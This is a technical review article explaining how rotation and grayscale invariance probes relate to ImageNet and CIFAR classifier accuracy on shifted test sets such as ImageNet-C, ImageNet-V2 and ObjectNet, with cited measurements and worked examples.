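# Rotation and grayscale invariance as probes of how ImageNet and CIFAR classifiers generalise to shifted data

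## Classifiers, invariance and test sets that differ from the training data

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "truck" or "frog". Developers train it on pictures that people have already labelled with the right class. They then measure its accuracy, the share of correct predictions, on labelled pictures kept out of training. That figure holds only for pictures of the same kind. When the camera, the style or the way of choosing pictures changes, accuracy usually falls, and nobody can compute by how much without labelling some of the new pictures.

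Rotation and grayscale probes are meant to give some indication of a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled pictures. A tester turns each picture by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or removes its colour, and checks whether the classifier still predicts the same class. This stability is called invariance. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, measured it for 150 classifiers of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and for 90 classifiers of CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten classes. The more invariant classifiers tended to be more accurate, even on pictures quite unlike the training data.

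Labels are usually missing in deployment because an operator who knew the class of every picture would not need the classifier. Getting labels afterwards takes a lot of work. To build a new ImageNet test set, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, had at least ten crowd workers judge each candidate image and then reviewed the results by hand. In medicine the labeller has to be a specialist, and there is a real need to check accuracy. Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, point to health care providers in Thailand who found that laboratory-tuned classifiers for diabetic eye disease did worse in the field. A usable estimate of accuracy on unlabelled pictures would let operators rely on a model where it works and bring in a person where it does not, as Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *ODP-Bench*.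 It would also help them choose among several models for a new setting, although a score that rises and falls with accuracy would be enough for that.

### From an image to a predicted class

A colour picture reaches the classifier as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A CIFAR-10 image measures 32 by 32 pixels, so it amounts to 3,072 numbers. The network passes them through a series of layers, whose intermediate outputs go by the name of features, and ends with one score per class. A function called softmax then turns the scores z₁ to z_K, for K classes, into probabilities:

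p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability (0.67 here) is its confidence.

A classifier's confidence can differ from its chance of being right. An ordinary classifier's probabilities must sum to one across the listed classes, so it has no output for "none of these". In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 2,000 images of things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes that a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, placed in one of those classes with high confidence. They chose the images for this failure, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how common it is, but the same images also misled networks that were not used to select them. Classifiers also differ in calibration,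 which is how closely their confidence matches their actual success rate, so comparing raw confidence between models is risky.

### Invariance and equivariance

A classifier is invariant to a transformation T, such as a quarter turn, on an image x if it predicts the same class for T(x) as for x, even if the probabilities change. For example, if the confidence in "frog" drops from 0.9 to 0.5 but "frog" is still the top class, the prediction has not changed. A measure that reflects the drop may still be useful, and effective invariance, the score that Deng and colleagues propose, does this.

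A network's internal features are equivariant if transforming the image changes them in a predictable way, so that someone with access to the features could tell which transformation was applied. In symbols, g(T(x)) = T′(g(x)), where T transforms the image x, g computes the features and T′ is the matching change in them. Convolutional networks are the standard example. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so shifting the image sideways shifts the map of filter responses by the same amount, apart from effects at the image's borders. Convolution does not guarantee equivariance to rotation, because a filter that responds to vertical edges will not respond to the same edges after a quarter turn.

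A network can have equivariant features and still make invariant predictions if its features encode an object's orientation and its last layer discards that information. A test based only on predictions cannot distinguish this network from one whose features never encoded orientation.

Invariance also does not imply correctness. A classifier that outputs "cat" for every image is invariant to every transformation. For some tasks, invariance is undesirable because the transformation can change the correct label. For example, a digit classifier should not give the same output for a 6 and an upside-down 6, which looks like a 9.

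Invariance is convenient to measure because it requires no labels. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) define "corruption robustness" as the probability that the prediction on a damaged image equals the true class, averaged over kinds of damage. They define "perturbation robustness" as the probability that the prediction on a slightly altered image equals the prediction on the original, which can be computed without knowing the true class. Even when an object's size changed only a little from frame to frame, an 18-layer ResNet switched its predicted class between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. Hendrycks and Dietterich left class probabilities out of these stability measures because models differ in calibration.

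### In-distribution and out-of-distribution test sets

An in-distribution (ID) test set comes from the same process as the training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images from one collection effort. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, which researchers routinely use as the test set. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set has some or all of the same classes, but its images differ in source, style or quality. The difference can be small, as when researchers carefully repeat the original collection process, or large, as when the test images show embroidered versions of the objects.

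The table lists the OOD sets that matter for invariance studies, with sizes as their makers give them unless the text below explains otherwise.

| Test set | Images | Classes | What differs from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 50,000 in each of 75 versions | 1,000 | Synthetic noise, blur, weather, digital damage |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10,000 per corruption and severity | 10 | The same kinds of damage |
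| CIFAR-10.1 | 2,021 or 2,000 | 10 | Repeated data collection |
| ImageNet-V2 | Three versions of 10,000 | 1,000 | Repeated data collection |
| CINIC-10, test split | 90,000, of which 70,000 are new | 10 | Images from ImageNet, shrunk |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Art, toys, cartoons and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | Black-and-white sketches |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong |
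| ObjectNet | 50,000, of which 18,574 are usable | 313, of which 113 are in ImageNet | Random pose, background and viewpoint |

**Synthetic corruptions.** Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying fifteen corruption algorithms, each at five severities, to the ImageNet validation images. The simulated corruptions include sensor noise, several kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog and JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C does the same with the CIFAR-10 test images. Some later papers, including one by Yu and colleagues, count nineteen corruption types because Hendrycks and Dietterich also released four extra types for tuning, so that nobody would need to tune on the main fifteen. One of the four is Gaussian blur, which Deng and colleagues use at its highest severity as a separate test set called ImageNet-Blur.

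The main measure for ImageNet-C, mean corruption error (mCE), compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For each of the fifteen corruptions, one adds up the model's error rates over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet. The mCE is the average of these ratios as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100. A ResNet-50 scored 76.7, which means it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that its error rate was 76.7%. On clean images its error rate was 23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet. A second version of the measure first subtracts each model's clean error, so that only the deterioration counts. The ResNet-50 scored 105 on this version because corruption increased its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's. Most of the apparent gain in robustness since 2012 was therefore a gain in ordinary accuracy. This was already less true of the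 larger networks in the same study, such as a ResNeXt-101 that scored 62.2 on the main measure and 80.1 on the second.

**Repeated data collection.** Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built CIFAR-10.1 to test whether classifiers would do as well on a new test set collected by the original method. CIFAR-10 is a cleaned subset of Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures grouped by search keyword. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, they drew new images from Tiny Images and matched the mix of keywords within each class, including the share of stealth bombers among the airplanes. One author picked candidates, another filtered them, and they removed near-duplicates of existing CIFAR-10 images. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was finished.

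The accuracy of common VGG and ResNet networks fell from about 93% to about 85%. The best of the thirty models fell from 97.1% to 93.0%, and the ranking of the models barely changed. Sampling error, at roughly ±1.2 percentage points, is too small to explain these drops. Adding half of the new images to the training data hardly helped (accuracy was about 85.2% on the remaining half, compared with 84.9% before), which suggests that the difference between the two sets is subtle.

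The set exists in two versions, which is why papers disagree about its size. The main results use v4, which has 2,021 images and too few ships. The other version, v6, is class-balanced and has exactly 2,000. These names come from the project's own notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *CIFAR-10.1* (2018), where the makers recommend v6. The two versions share more than 90% of their images and give very similar accuracies, so the choice between them matters little.

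ImageNet-V2 repeats the exercise for ImageNet, using photographs from Flickr and crowd workers who marked which candidates showed the target class. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency, and the 2019 study used it to build three versions of the set. In the version closest to the original validation images (average frequency 0.73, against 0.71 for the originals), accuracy was 11.8 points lower on average than on the originals. It was 3.2 points lower in a version with an average frequency of 0.85, and 2.1 points higher in the version with the most readily selected images, at 0.93. All three contain correctly labelled photographs from one pool, so a detail of the cleaning procedure changed accuracy by about 14 points. The largest drop is disputed. Basart and colleagues cite an estimate by Engstrom and colleagues that correcting for statistical bias in the construction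 reduces it to 3.6%.

**New sources and styles.** CINIC-10 needs more care than most test sets. Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018), in *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, combined all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images with 210,000 ImageNet images shrunk to the same size, then divided them into three splits of 90,000, each with 20,000 images from CIFAR-10. The test split contains the entire CIFAR-10 test set plus 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which a CIFAR-10 classifier has typically memorised. Deng and colleagues describe the test set as 90,000 images sampled from ImageNet. That total is correct, but 20,000 of the images come from CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues give the size as 70,000, which is the number of ImageNet images alone.

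The score depends on whether the classifier is tested on the full split or only on the new images, which are the shrunken ImageNet ones. A classifier that gets 100% on its training images, 93% on the CIFAR-10 test images and 70% on the shrunken ImageNet images would score about 76% on the full split.

ImageNet's annotators had instructions to exclude drawings and paintings. ImageNet-R, by Basart and colleagues, collects renditions of this kind, including paintings, origami, tattoos, plush toys and video game graphics. A ResNet-50 had an error rate of 7.9% on ordinary images of the same 200 classes and 63.9% on the renditions. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) present ImageNet-Sketch in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. It has about fifty sketches for each of the 1,000 classes, with flipped and rotated copies added to classes that had too few. Yu and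 colleagues list its size as 50,889, not 50,000. ImageNet-R also includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so results on these two sets are not fully independent evidence.

ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues chose because classifiers failed on them. They downloaded images from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and deleted every image that either of two ResNet-50 networks classified correctly or assigned more than 15% confidence to the true class. They then selected clear, single-class pictures by hand. For dragonflies, this left only 80 of 81,413 downloaded images. A DenseNet-121 that was not used in the filtering got about 2% right, while ordinary classifiers reach 90% or more on normal images of the same classes. They estimated human accuracy at about 90%. Scores on ImageNet-A are hard to interpret as real-world accuracy because the set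 is difficult by design, particularly for one family of networks. By 2022, Deng and colleagues found that models with much larger training sets scored well above most standard models, whose scores were low.

ObjectNet takes the opposite approach and controls how the photographs are taken. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues asked crowd workers to photograph household objects at home in a randomly assigned pose, with an assigned background and viewpoint. Classifiers from 2012 to 2018 did 40 to 45% worse on these photographs than on ImageNet. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argues that part of the drop may come from giving whole scenes to networks trained on pictures of single objects. It also counts 18,574 images in the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, a figure some papers give as the size of ObjectNet as a whole. "Rotation" in ObjectNet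 means the object's pose in the room, such as a chair lying on its back, whereas a rotation probe turns the whole photograph.

### Measuring whether two quantities rise together

Studies of invariance typically plot one point per classifier, with invariance on one axis and accuracy on the other, and summarise the plot with two correlation coefficients. Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line. It is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 (all points on a falling line) to 1 (all points on a rising line). Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so it measures only how well the two orderings agree.

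Suppose four models have values 1, 2, 3 and 4 on one measure and 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 on another. Spearman's rho is 1 because the two orderings agree completely, but Pearson's r is 0.82 because the points lie on a curve. Taking logarithms of the second measure raises r to 1. Pearson's r therefore depends on the choice of scale, while rho does not change under any rescaling that preserves order. Pearson's r can also be high when a cluster of weak models lies far from a cluster of strong ones, even if the two measures are unrelated within each cluster.

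Raising accuracy by one percentage point halves the errors when it starts at 98%, but removes only 2% of them when it starts at 50%. Logit scaling accounts for this difference by replacing an accuracy a with log(a/(1−a)), using the natural logarithm. An accuracy of 0.50 maps to 0, 0.90 to about 2.2 and 0.99 to about 4.6. The step from 0.98 to 0.99 then has length 0.70, and the step from 0.50 to 0.51 has length 0.04. Recht and colleagues used probit scaling, a similar transformation based on the normal distribution, and found that it fitted their accuracies better than the raw percentages did.

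Unless they state otherwise, Deng and colleagues compute both coefficients from the plain invariance score and the logit-scaled accuracy. Logit scaling also stretches differences between very low accuracies. On ImageNet-A, 1% and 2% accuracy differ by 75 images, but after logit scaling they are as far apart as 50% and 67%.

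## What rotating an image does to a classifier's prediction

To run the rotation probe, a tester crops each image to a square and compares the classifier's prediction for it with the predictions after the image is turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. This takes 200,000 predictions on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Deng and colleagues average their invariance score over the three angles. They leave out other angles because turning an image by, say, 30 degrees also damages it.

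### Right angles and other angles

With rows and columns numbered from 0 to n − 1, a clockwise quarter turn of a square image moves the pixel in row i and column j to row j and column n − 1 − i. The turn only rearranges the pixels, so the turned image has the same colours in the same amounts, and three more quarter turns restore the original.

Other angles do not work out so neatly. If u and v are a pixel's distances from the centre of the image, a turn by an angle θ moves it to

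u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ

Rotating an image by 30 degrees moves the pixel at (10, 0) to (8.66, 5), which lies between pixels. Software therefore fills the new grid by interpolation, usually taking a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, which blurs fine detail. The rotated square also no longer fits its frame, leaving about 15% of the frame empty at 30 degrees and about 17% at 45 degrees. The same share of the original image is cut off.

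Rotating an image leaves empty corners, and the way they are filled affects accuracy. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested a CIFAR-10 network on randomly rotated and shifted images. It classified 60.8% correctly when they filled the gaps with black and 66.4% when they used a reflection of the image's edge. To check whether the lost corners explain the errors, they also placed each image on a larger black canvas, so that nothing fell outside the frame, and trained networks on these images. Accuracy still fell from 91.8% to 70.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 46.6% on ImageNet. Missing content is therefore not the main cause of the errors, although this check does not rule out an effect of interpolation.

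### Why ordinary classifiers are not rotation invariant

Many convolutional networks end by averaging each filter's responses over all positions. Shifting the image moves the responses but leaves their average unchanged, as long as no layer skips positions and the object stays clear of the borders. Azulay and Weiss (2018) give a short proof of this in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*

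Averaging over positions does not make a classifier invariant to rotation. Consider a two-by-two filter with weights of 1 in its left column and −1 in its right. On a patch with 1s in the left column and 0s in the right, the filter gives 2. After a quarter turn, the patch has 1s in the top row and 0s in the bottom, and the filter gives 0. Another filter may respond to the turned patch, but later layers will treat the two responses alike only if they have learned to during training.

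In practice, even shifts can change a prediction, because several layers in most networks keep only every second response to save computation. A filter's response at one exact spot may be kept when the spot is on an even pixel and discarded when it is on an odd one. Azulay and Weiss shifted the crop of 1,000 random ImageNet images by one pixel, a change that people cannot see. The predicted class changed for about 6% of images with a ResNet-50 from one software library and for 14% with a ResNet-50 from another. When they first shrank the images and placed them on a black background, the figure approached 30% for some networks.

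This effect probably also partly influences the rotation probe. In an image 224 pixels wide, a quarter turn moves row i to column 223 − i, so even rows become odd columns and odd rows become even columns. A layer that keeps every second response will then keep different ones, so a few predictions may change because of this sampling rather than the object's new orientation.

Azulay and Weiss also trained two small CIFAR-10 networks, one with skipping and one without. Both reached about 80% accuracy, although only the one without skipping was completely invariant to shifts.

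Vision transformers, the other common type of classifier, cut the image into square patches of, for example, 14 by 14 pixels. They list each patch's pixels in a fixed order, multiply the list by learned weights, and add a positional encoding, a set of numbers that marks the patch's position. A quarter turn reorders the pixels within every patch and moves nearly every patch, and nothing in the design ensures that the output stays the same.

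A network of either type could learn rotation invariance from rotated examples, but standard training provides hardly any. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual recipe for supervised classifiers, which varies the training images by random crops and left-right flips. The photographs are mostly upright. *Objaverse* (2022), which presents a large collection of 3D models, notes that ImageNet's subjects generally face the camera in a standard orientation.

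*Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (Maheshwari, 2022) shows the effect of training on images flipped left to right. Flipping the ImageNet validation images the same way lowered the accuracy of two ResNets and a vision transformer by at most 0.2 percentage points. Flipping them upside down lowered it by between 24 and 30 points. A half turn is an upside-down flip followed by a left-right flip, so it should lower accuracy about as much as the upside-down flip alone, although Maheshwari did not test it.

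The invariance a network learns from varied training images may apply only to images that resemble them. Azulay and Weiss measured how closely each test image resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. One-pixel shifts almost never changed the prediction for the most typical images, but changed it almost 30% of the time for the least typical. One network's confidence in an image also predicted, somewhat less well, how stable other networks would be on it. If the same holds for rotation, a classifier's stability under a quarter turn depends partly on how typical the upright photograph is.

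### When a turn changes the correct answer

The probe counts every changed prediction as an error, which is fair only if the rotated image still belongs to the same class. This is a safe assumption for aerial photographs and flowers seen from above. It is also safe for many microscope images of materials, which have no preferred direction, as Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) point out in *What DINO Saw*.

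Most photographs have a top and a bottom, and networks can distinguish them. The network in *Why my photos look sideways or upside down?* (2017) identified the correct orientation of photographs with 95% accuracy, close to human performance. For many classes, rotation doesn't change the correct label. An upside-down truck is still a truck, and none of CIFAR-10's ten kinds of animal and vehicle becomes another when rotated.

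Even so, orientation can be good evidence about the class. Sloths hang below branches, while most other mammals stand on top of them. ImageNet has separate classes for soup bowls and domes, and an upside-down bowl looks rather like a dome. A classifier that uses orientation in such cases is less invariant to rotation but may well be more accurate.

The assumption that rotation leaves the correct label unchanged fails for written characters. A half turn makes a 6 into a 9, a "d" into a "p" and an "n" into a "u", and a quarter turn makes an "N" into a "Z". Suppose a test set contains the ten digits in equal numbers. A perfect classifier labels each upside-down 6 as a 9 and each upside-down 9 as a 6, so a half turn changes its prediction on at least 20% of the images. A classifier that ignores orientation completely never changes its prediction, so the probe would rank it above the perfect classifier,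 even though it cannot distinguish 6 from 9 and labels at most about 90% of the digits correctly.

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 mostly contain objects that keep the same label when rotated, so the rotation probe suits them. Anyone using it on road signs, handwriting or X-rays should first check whether rotating an image changes its correct label.

### How much accuracy falls on turned images

In one of the first careful measurements, Engstrom and colleagues rotated each test image by a random angle of up to 30 degrees in either direction and filled the corners with black. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 75.4% for a standard ResNet on CIFAR-10, and from 76.0% to 67.9% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

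They then tried 31 evenly spaced angles in the same range and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly at every angle. Accuracy dropped to 24.7% on CIFAR-10 and 45.0% on ImageNet. The angles that caused errors did not form one continuous block, so a network can be right at 10 and 20 degrees and wrong at 15. A probe with three fixed angles samples very little of this irregular pattern, and high accuracy at right angles does not guarantee high accuracy under a slight tilt.

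Training a classifier on randomly rotated and shifted images can lower its accuracy on upright images or leave it unchanged, depending on the method. On CIFAR-10, adding such images to the training data raised accuracy on rotated images to 91.1%. On ImageNet, it raised that accuracy only to 69.3%. The retrained ImageNet network no longer lost accuracy when images were rotated, but its accuracy on upright images fell from 76.0% to 66.0%. Engstrom and colleagues avoided this drop by making ten random versions of each training image and training on the one the network classified worst. That network scored 76.1% on upright images and 73.7% on rotated ones.

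Maheshwari's measurements all use the full ImageNet validation set and include a 90-degree rotation. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for clockwise rotations.

| Angle | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 76.1 | 78.3 | 76.6 |
| 5° | 75.5 | 77.8 | 75.9 |
| 10° | 74.5 | 77.1 | 74.4 |
| 25° | 69.4 | 73.2 | 69.1 |
| 45° | 60.9 | 65.9 | 59.9 |
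| 90° | 49.7 | 53.4 | 46.5 |

Accuracy is lower at 90 degrees than at 45, even though the image at 90 degrees has no blur or empty corners. The orientation itself must therefore cause most of the drop in accuracy at 90 degrees. At 45 degrees, the figures don't show how much of the drop comes from the orientation and how much from the blur and empty corners.

Two models with nearly the same accuracy can also respond differently to rotation. In the table, the transformer is half a point more accurate than the ResNet-50 on upright images but three points less accurate after a quarter turn. Three models are too few to establish a general trend, but this difference is a reason not to rely on the probe when choosing between models with very similar accuracy.

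These figures measure accuracy on rotated images, not invariance. The ResNet-50's fall from 76.1% to 49.7% means that its prediction changed on at least 26.4% of the images, since an image that goes from right to wrong must have received a new prediction. The network must have classified at least 25.8% of the images correctly both times, because the two accuracies add up to 125.8%. The share of unchanged predictions could therefore be anywhere between 25.8% and 73.6%, depending on how often the network repeats its mistakes, which cannot be determined from accuracy alone.

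More recent models have the same problem. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, report that pretrained vision models still often misclassify rotated inputs, and they turn images back to a typical position before classifying them. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*. They show that CLIP, a widely used model trained on images and their captions, misclassifies objects seen from unusual viewpoints, and they attribute this partly to the excess of upright pictures on the internet. *Lost in Translation* (2024) tested DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled images, and an open version of CLIP, and concluded that modern networks still struggle with small shifts.

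*Objaverse* also tested CLIP's classification on computer renderings of objects in twelve random orientations. CLIP recognised many objects from at least one orientation but missed them from others. As in ObjectNet, the rotation changed the object's pose rather than turning the whole image, so the result is weak evidence of how rotating an image affects a prediction.

### What happens to the features of newer vision models

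Much recent work on rotation examines encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2, which turn an image into a list of features for other programs to use. An encoder alone does not predict a class, so these tests show how rotation changes its features, but not whether a classifier built on them would change its prediction.

In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) compared the features of upright and rotated images of written characters from 50 scripts, as well as printed and handwritten English letters. They used four encoders: CLIP and SigLIP, which both learned from captions, DINOv2, and the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. They measured cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction. Similarity stayed high for rotations up to about 30 degrees and then fell for all four encoders.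 It fell most for DINOv2, especially on printed letters, and less for SigLIP and Qwen2.5-VL. Similarity fell steadily for English letters, but for many of the other scripts it rose again at some angles.

They chose characters partly because the white background hides the empty corners. But rotating a character can change its label, as when a quarter turn makes an "N" into a "Z". An encoder that gave both letters identical features would be of little use for reading, so lower similarity here is not necessarily a defect.

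Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the rotation angle could be predicted from the features, which is close to testing for equivariance. They gave a linear classifier the features of the upright and rotated character and had it choose among nine angles from 10 to 90 degrees. On scripts it had not seen in training, its accuracy was 93.3% with DINOv2's features, 83.3% with Qwen2.5-VL's, 83.1% with CLIP's and 78.3% with SigLIP's, compared with 11.1% for guessing. DINOv2's features, which gave the highest accuracy, also changed the most under rotation. Accuracy was above 99% at exactly 90 degrees with all four encoders. This may be partly because 90 degrees was the only angle that involved no interpolation, so the classifier could have identified it from the image's sharpness.

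Pawlowsky and colleagues got a clearer result with photographs. They trained a linear classifier on features from a small version of DINOv2 to label each part of a photograph with the object it belongs to (segmentation). They scored it by mean intersection over union, which divides the area where the predicted and true regions of a class overlap by the area the two cover together, then averages over classes. They rotated each test photograph by 90 degrees, computed the features, rotated the grid of features back, and applied the same linear classifier. The score fell from 0.762 to 0.456. Flipping the photographs upside down lowered it to 0.476, while shifting them, with the part pushed off one side wrapping around to the other, barely changed it (0.760).

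The same experiment helps explain why transformers are sensitive to rotation. Pawlowsky and colleagues also trained a version of DINOv2 without positional encoding to reproduce the original's features. Its score fell just as far, from 0.757 to 0.436. Since this version had no information about where each patch was, the changed pixel order within the patches must be enough to cause most of the loss.

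A whole-image classifier might lose less accuracy under rotation than these segmentation scores suggest, because it needs only one correct label per image. The linear classifier was also trained only on upright photographs. Its failure shows that rotation changed the features in a way it could not handle, but a classifier trained on rotated photographs might still find the objects.

### Rotation tests that are not about classification

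Mason and colleagues borrowed the mental rotation task from psychology, in which a person sees two pictures and decides whether they show the same object from different angles or an object and its mirror image. They made 20,000 pairs for each of several kinds of picture, including block figures, strings of letters and tables with fruit. They trained a small network to answer from the features of CLIP, DINOv2, its successor DINOv3 or a supervised vision transformer.

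The supervised transformer did worse than the other three. Mason and colleagues suggest that training on class labels favours invariance and discards information about an object's pose. Performance usually peaked in the middle layers and then declined. On the hardest block figures, only the largest DINOv3 model did better than chance, and only around its eighteenth layer.

This fits the idea that a network can encode orientation early and discard it before the final prediction. The evidence is indirect, though, because a layer can lose information about an object's pose without giving the same output for every orientation. Success at the task also does not show whether a classifier would name the object correctly.

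Other recent benchmarks test how well vision-language models describe rotations in words. In *RotBench* (2025), a model must classify a picture as turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly classified 99% of upright pictures but only 5% of upside-down ones. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found that nine open models averaged 84.2% accuracy at detecting whether an object had rotated, but only 39.2% at choosing among three ranges for the size of the rotation. On the second task, guessing would score 33.3%, and people scored 88.9%.

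A model can score low on these benchmarks and still be perfectly invariant to rotation. It may fail to detect that a picture of a dog is upside down, yet classify it as a dog every time. The scores also depend heavily on the language part of the model. Qiu and colleagues retrained only that part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on descriptions of sketches, none of which mentioned rotation, and its accuracy at recognising rotated sketches rose from 56.4% to 90.8%.

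Qiu and colleagues also asked such models to name the object in photographs turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. All six models they tested scored 100% with seven possible answers. Unlike in the rotation probe, each question showed the upright photograph next to the turned one, so a model could answer correctly without recognising the turned picture.

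## What removing colour does to a classifier's prediction

In the grayscale probe, the tester records the classifier's prediction for each colour image, converts the image to grayscale and runs the classifier again. This takes 100,000 predictions for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, half as many as the rotation probe. The conversion leaves every object in place but, unlike a quarter turn, destroys information.

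### From three colour values to one

The grey value Y of a pixel is a weighted average of its red, green and blue values:

Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

The weights roughly follow how bright each colour looks to people. They add up to 1, so a pixel that is already grey keeps its value. Because the network takes three numbers per pixel, the tester copies the grey value Y into all three channels.

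In grayscale, a bright red pixel with values (255, 0, 0) becomes 0.299 × 255 = 76.2, and a medium green one with values (0, 130, 0) becomes 0.587 × 130 = 76.3. Both round to 76, so a berry of that red would disappear against a leaf of that green. There are about 16.8 million possible colours and only 256 greys, so each grey stands for some 65,000 colours on average, and the grey image doesn't show which of them the original pixel had.

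The grayscale weights determine which colours merge. The scikit-image library uses 0.2125, 0.7154 and 0.0721 for red, green and blue, which would give the same two pixels grayscale values of 54 and 93. Studies that use different software therefore test slightly different transformations.

Converting an image to grayscale affects some of a network's filters much more than others. A filter that subtracts the green value from the red one gives 255 on the red pixel and −130 on the green one, but 0 on every grey pixel. A filter that compares light areas with dark ones works almost as it did before the conversion. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) reports that colour matters at every depth of a convolutional network, and most in the early layers.

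### When colour is the evidence

Unlike rotation, which can turn a 6 into a 9, removing colour never changes what a photograph shows. But it can remove the evidence for the correct label. A ripe strawberry is still ripe in a grey photograph, but it can look the same as an unripe one. Some species of bird can also look the same in grey. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) gives ImageNet's green snake class as an example of one that is hard to recognise without colour. When the evidence is gone, a classifier that changes its prediction is not making an avoidable mistake.

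The grayscale probe can favour the worse classifier, as the rotation probe can with upside-down digits. If two bird species differ only in colour, a classifier that uses colour can only guess on the grey images, so it changes its prediction on about half of them. A classifier that ignores colour can't tell the species apart even in the original images, but it never changes its prediction.

### How much accuracy falls on grey images

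How much accuracy a classifier loses without colour depends heavily on what it has to distinguish. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, used 16 broad categories such as dog, car and chair. They showed three people 1,280 ImageNet photographs each, half in colour and half in grey, for a fifth of a second per image, and tested three networks on the same task, counting any breed of dog as "dog". Accuracy was lower on the grey images by 7.7 percentage points for AlexNet, 3.8 for a 16-layer VGG network and 2.9 for GoogLeNet. The three people lost 0.5, 1.3 and 3.9 points. Only AlexNet lost more than every person, and the average human drop of 1.9 points is very uncertain because it comes from three people.

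Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested more recent networks in a follow-up, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They found that people and networks did about equally well on greyscale images, and also on images where every colour was swapped for its opposite at the same brightness. The networks did clearly worse than people on images rotated by multiples of 90 degrees.

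*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) also used 16 categories and tested 88 ImageNet networks. For 76 of them, accuracy barely changed between colour images, grey images and grey images with only 20% of the original contrast. The study excluded the other 12, including AlexNet, because their accuracy fell below 50% on the low-contrast images.

A test with 16 broad categories can miss many of the errors that colour loss could cause, such as mistaking a green snake for another snake or one finch for another. In a preliminary experiment, *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* scored the network VGG-M on individual ImageNet classes. The network's error rate on a subset of images rose from 27.5% in colour to 51.1% in grey. The number of classes may not fully explain this increase, because VGG-M is also an old network.

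Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, included grayscale in a comparison of what networks rely on. Removing colour harmed a conventionally trained ResNet-50 less than cutting the images into small tiles and shuffling them, which was the most harmful change and left the network with 28% of its original accuracy. However, they mostly picked photographs that another ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, and such easy images probably make any network look stable. They also found that models for everyday photographs relied mainly on shape, while models for medical images relied more on colour, which matters for anyone who wants to use the probe outside ImageNet.

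Removing colour lowers accuracy most on datasets with many similar classes. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (Singh, Bay and Mirabile, 2020) trained an 18-layer ResNet on colour images and tested it on colour and grey versions of the test set. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, first in colour and then in grey. "Colour jitter" means random changes to hue, saturation, contrast and brightness during training.

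| Dataset | Classes | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet | Pretrained, then colour jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (animals, vehicles) | 10 | 70.3 → 64.1 | 88.1 → 80.6 | 88.0 → 83.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (mixed objects) | 100 | 59.1 → 29.9 | 61.4 → 34.1 | 60.1 → 36.7 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets (breeds) | 37 | 68.6 → 47.8 | 88.5 → 72.1 | 88.2 → 72.9 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 200 | 61.4 → 12.4 | 77.4 → 31.0 | 75.1 → 38.9 |
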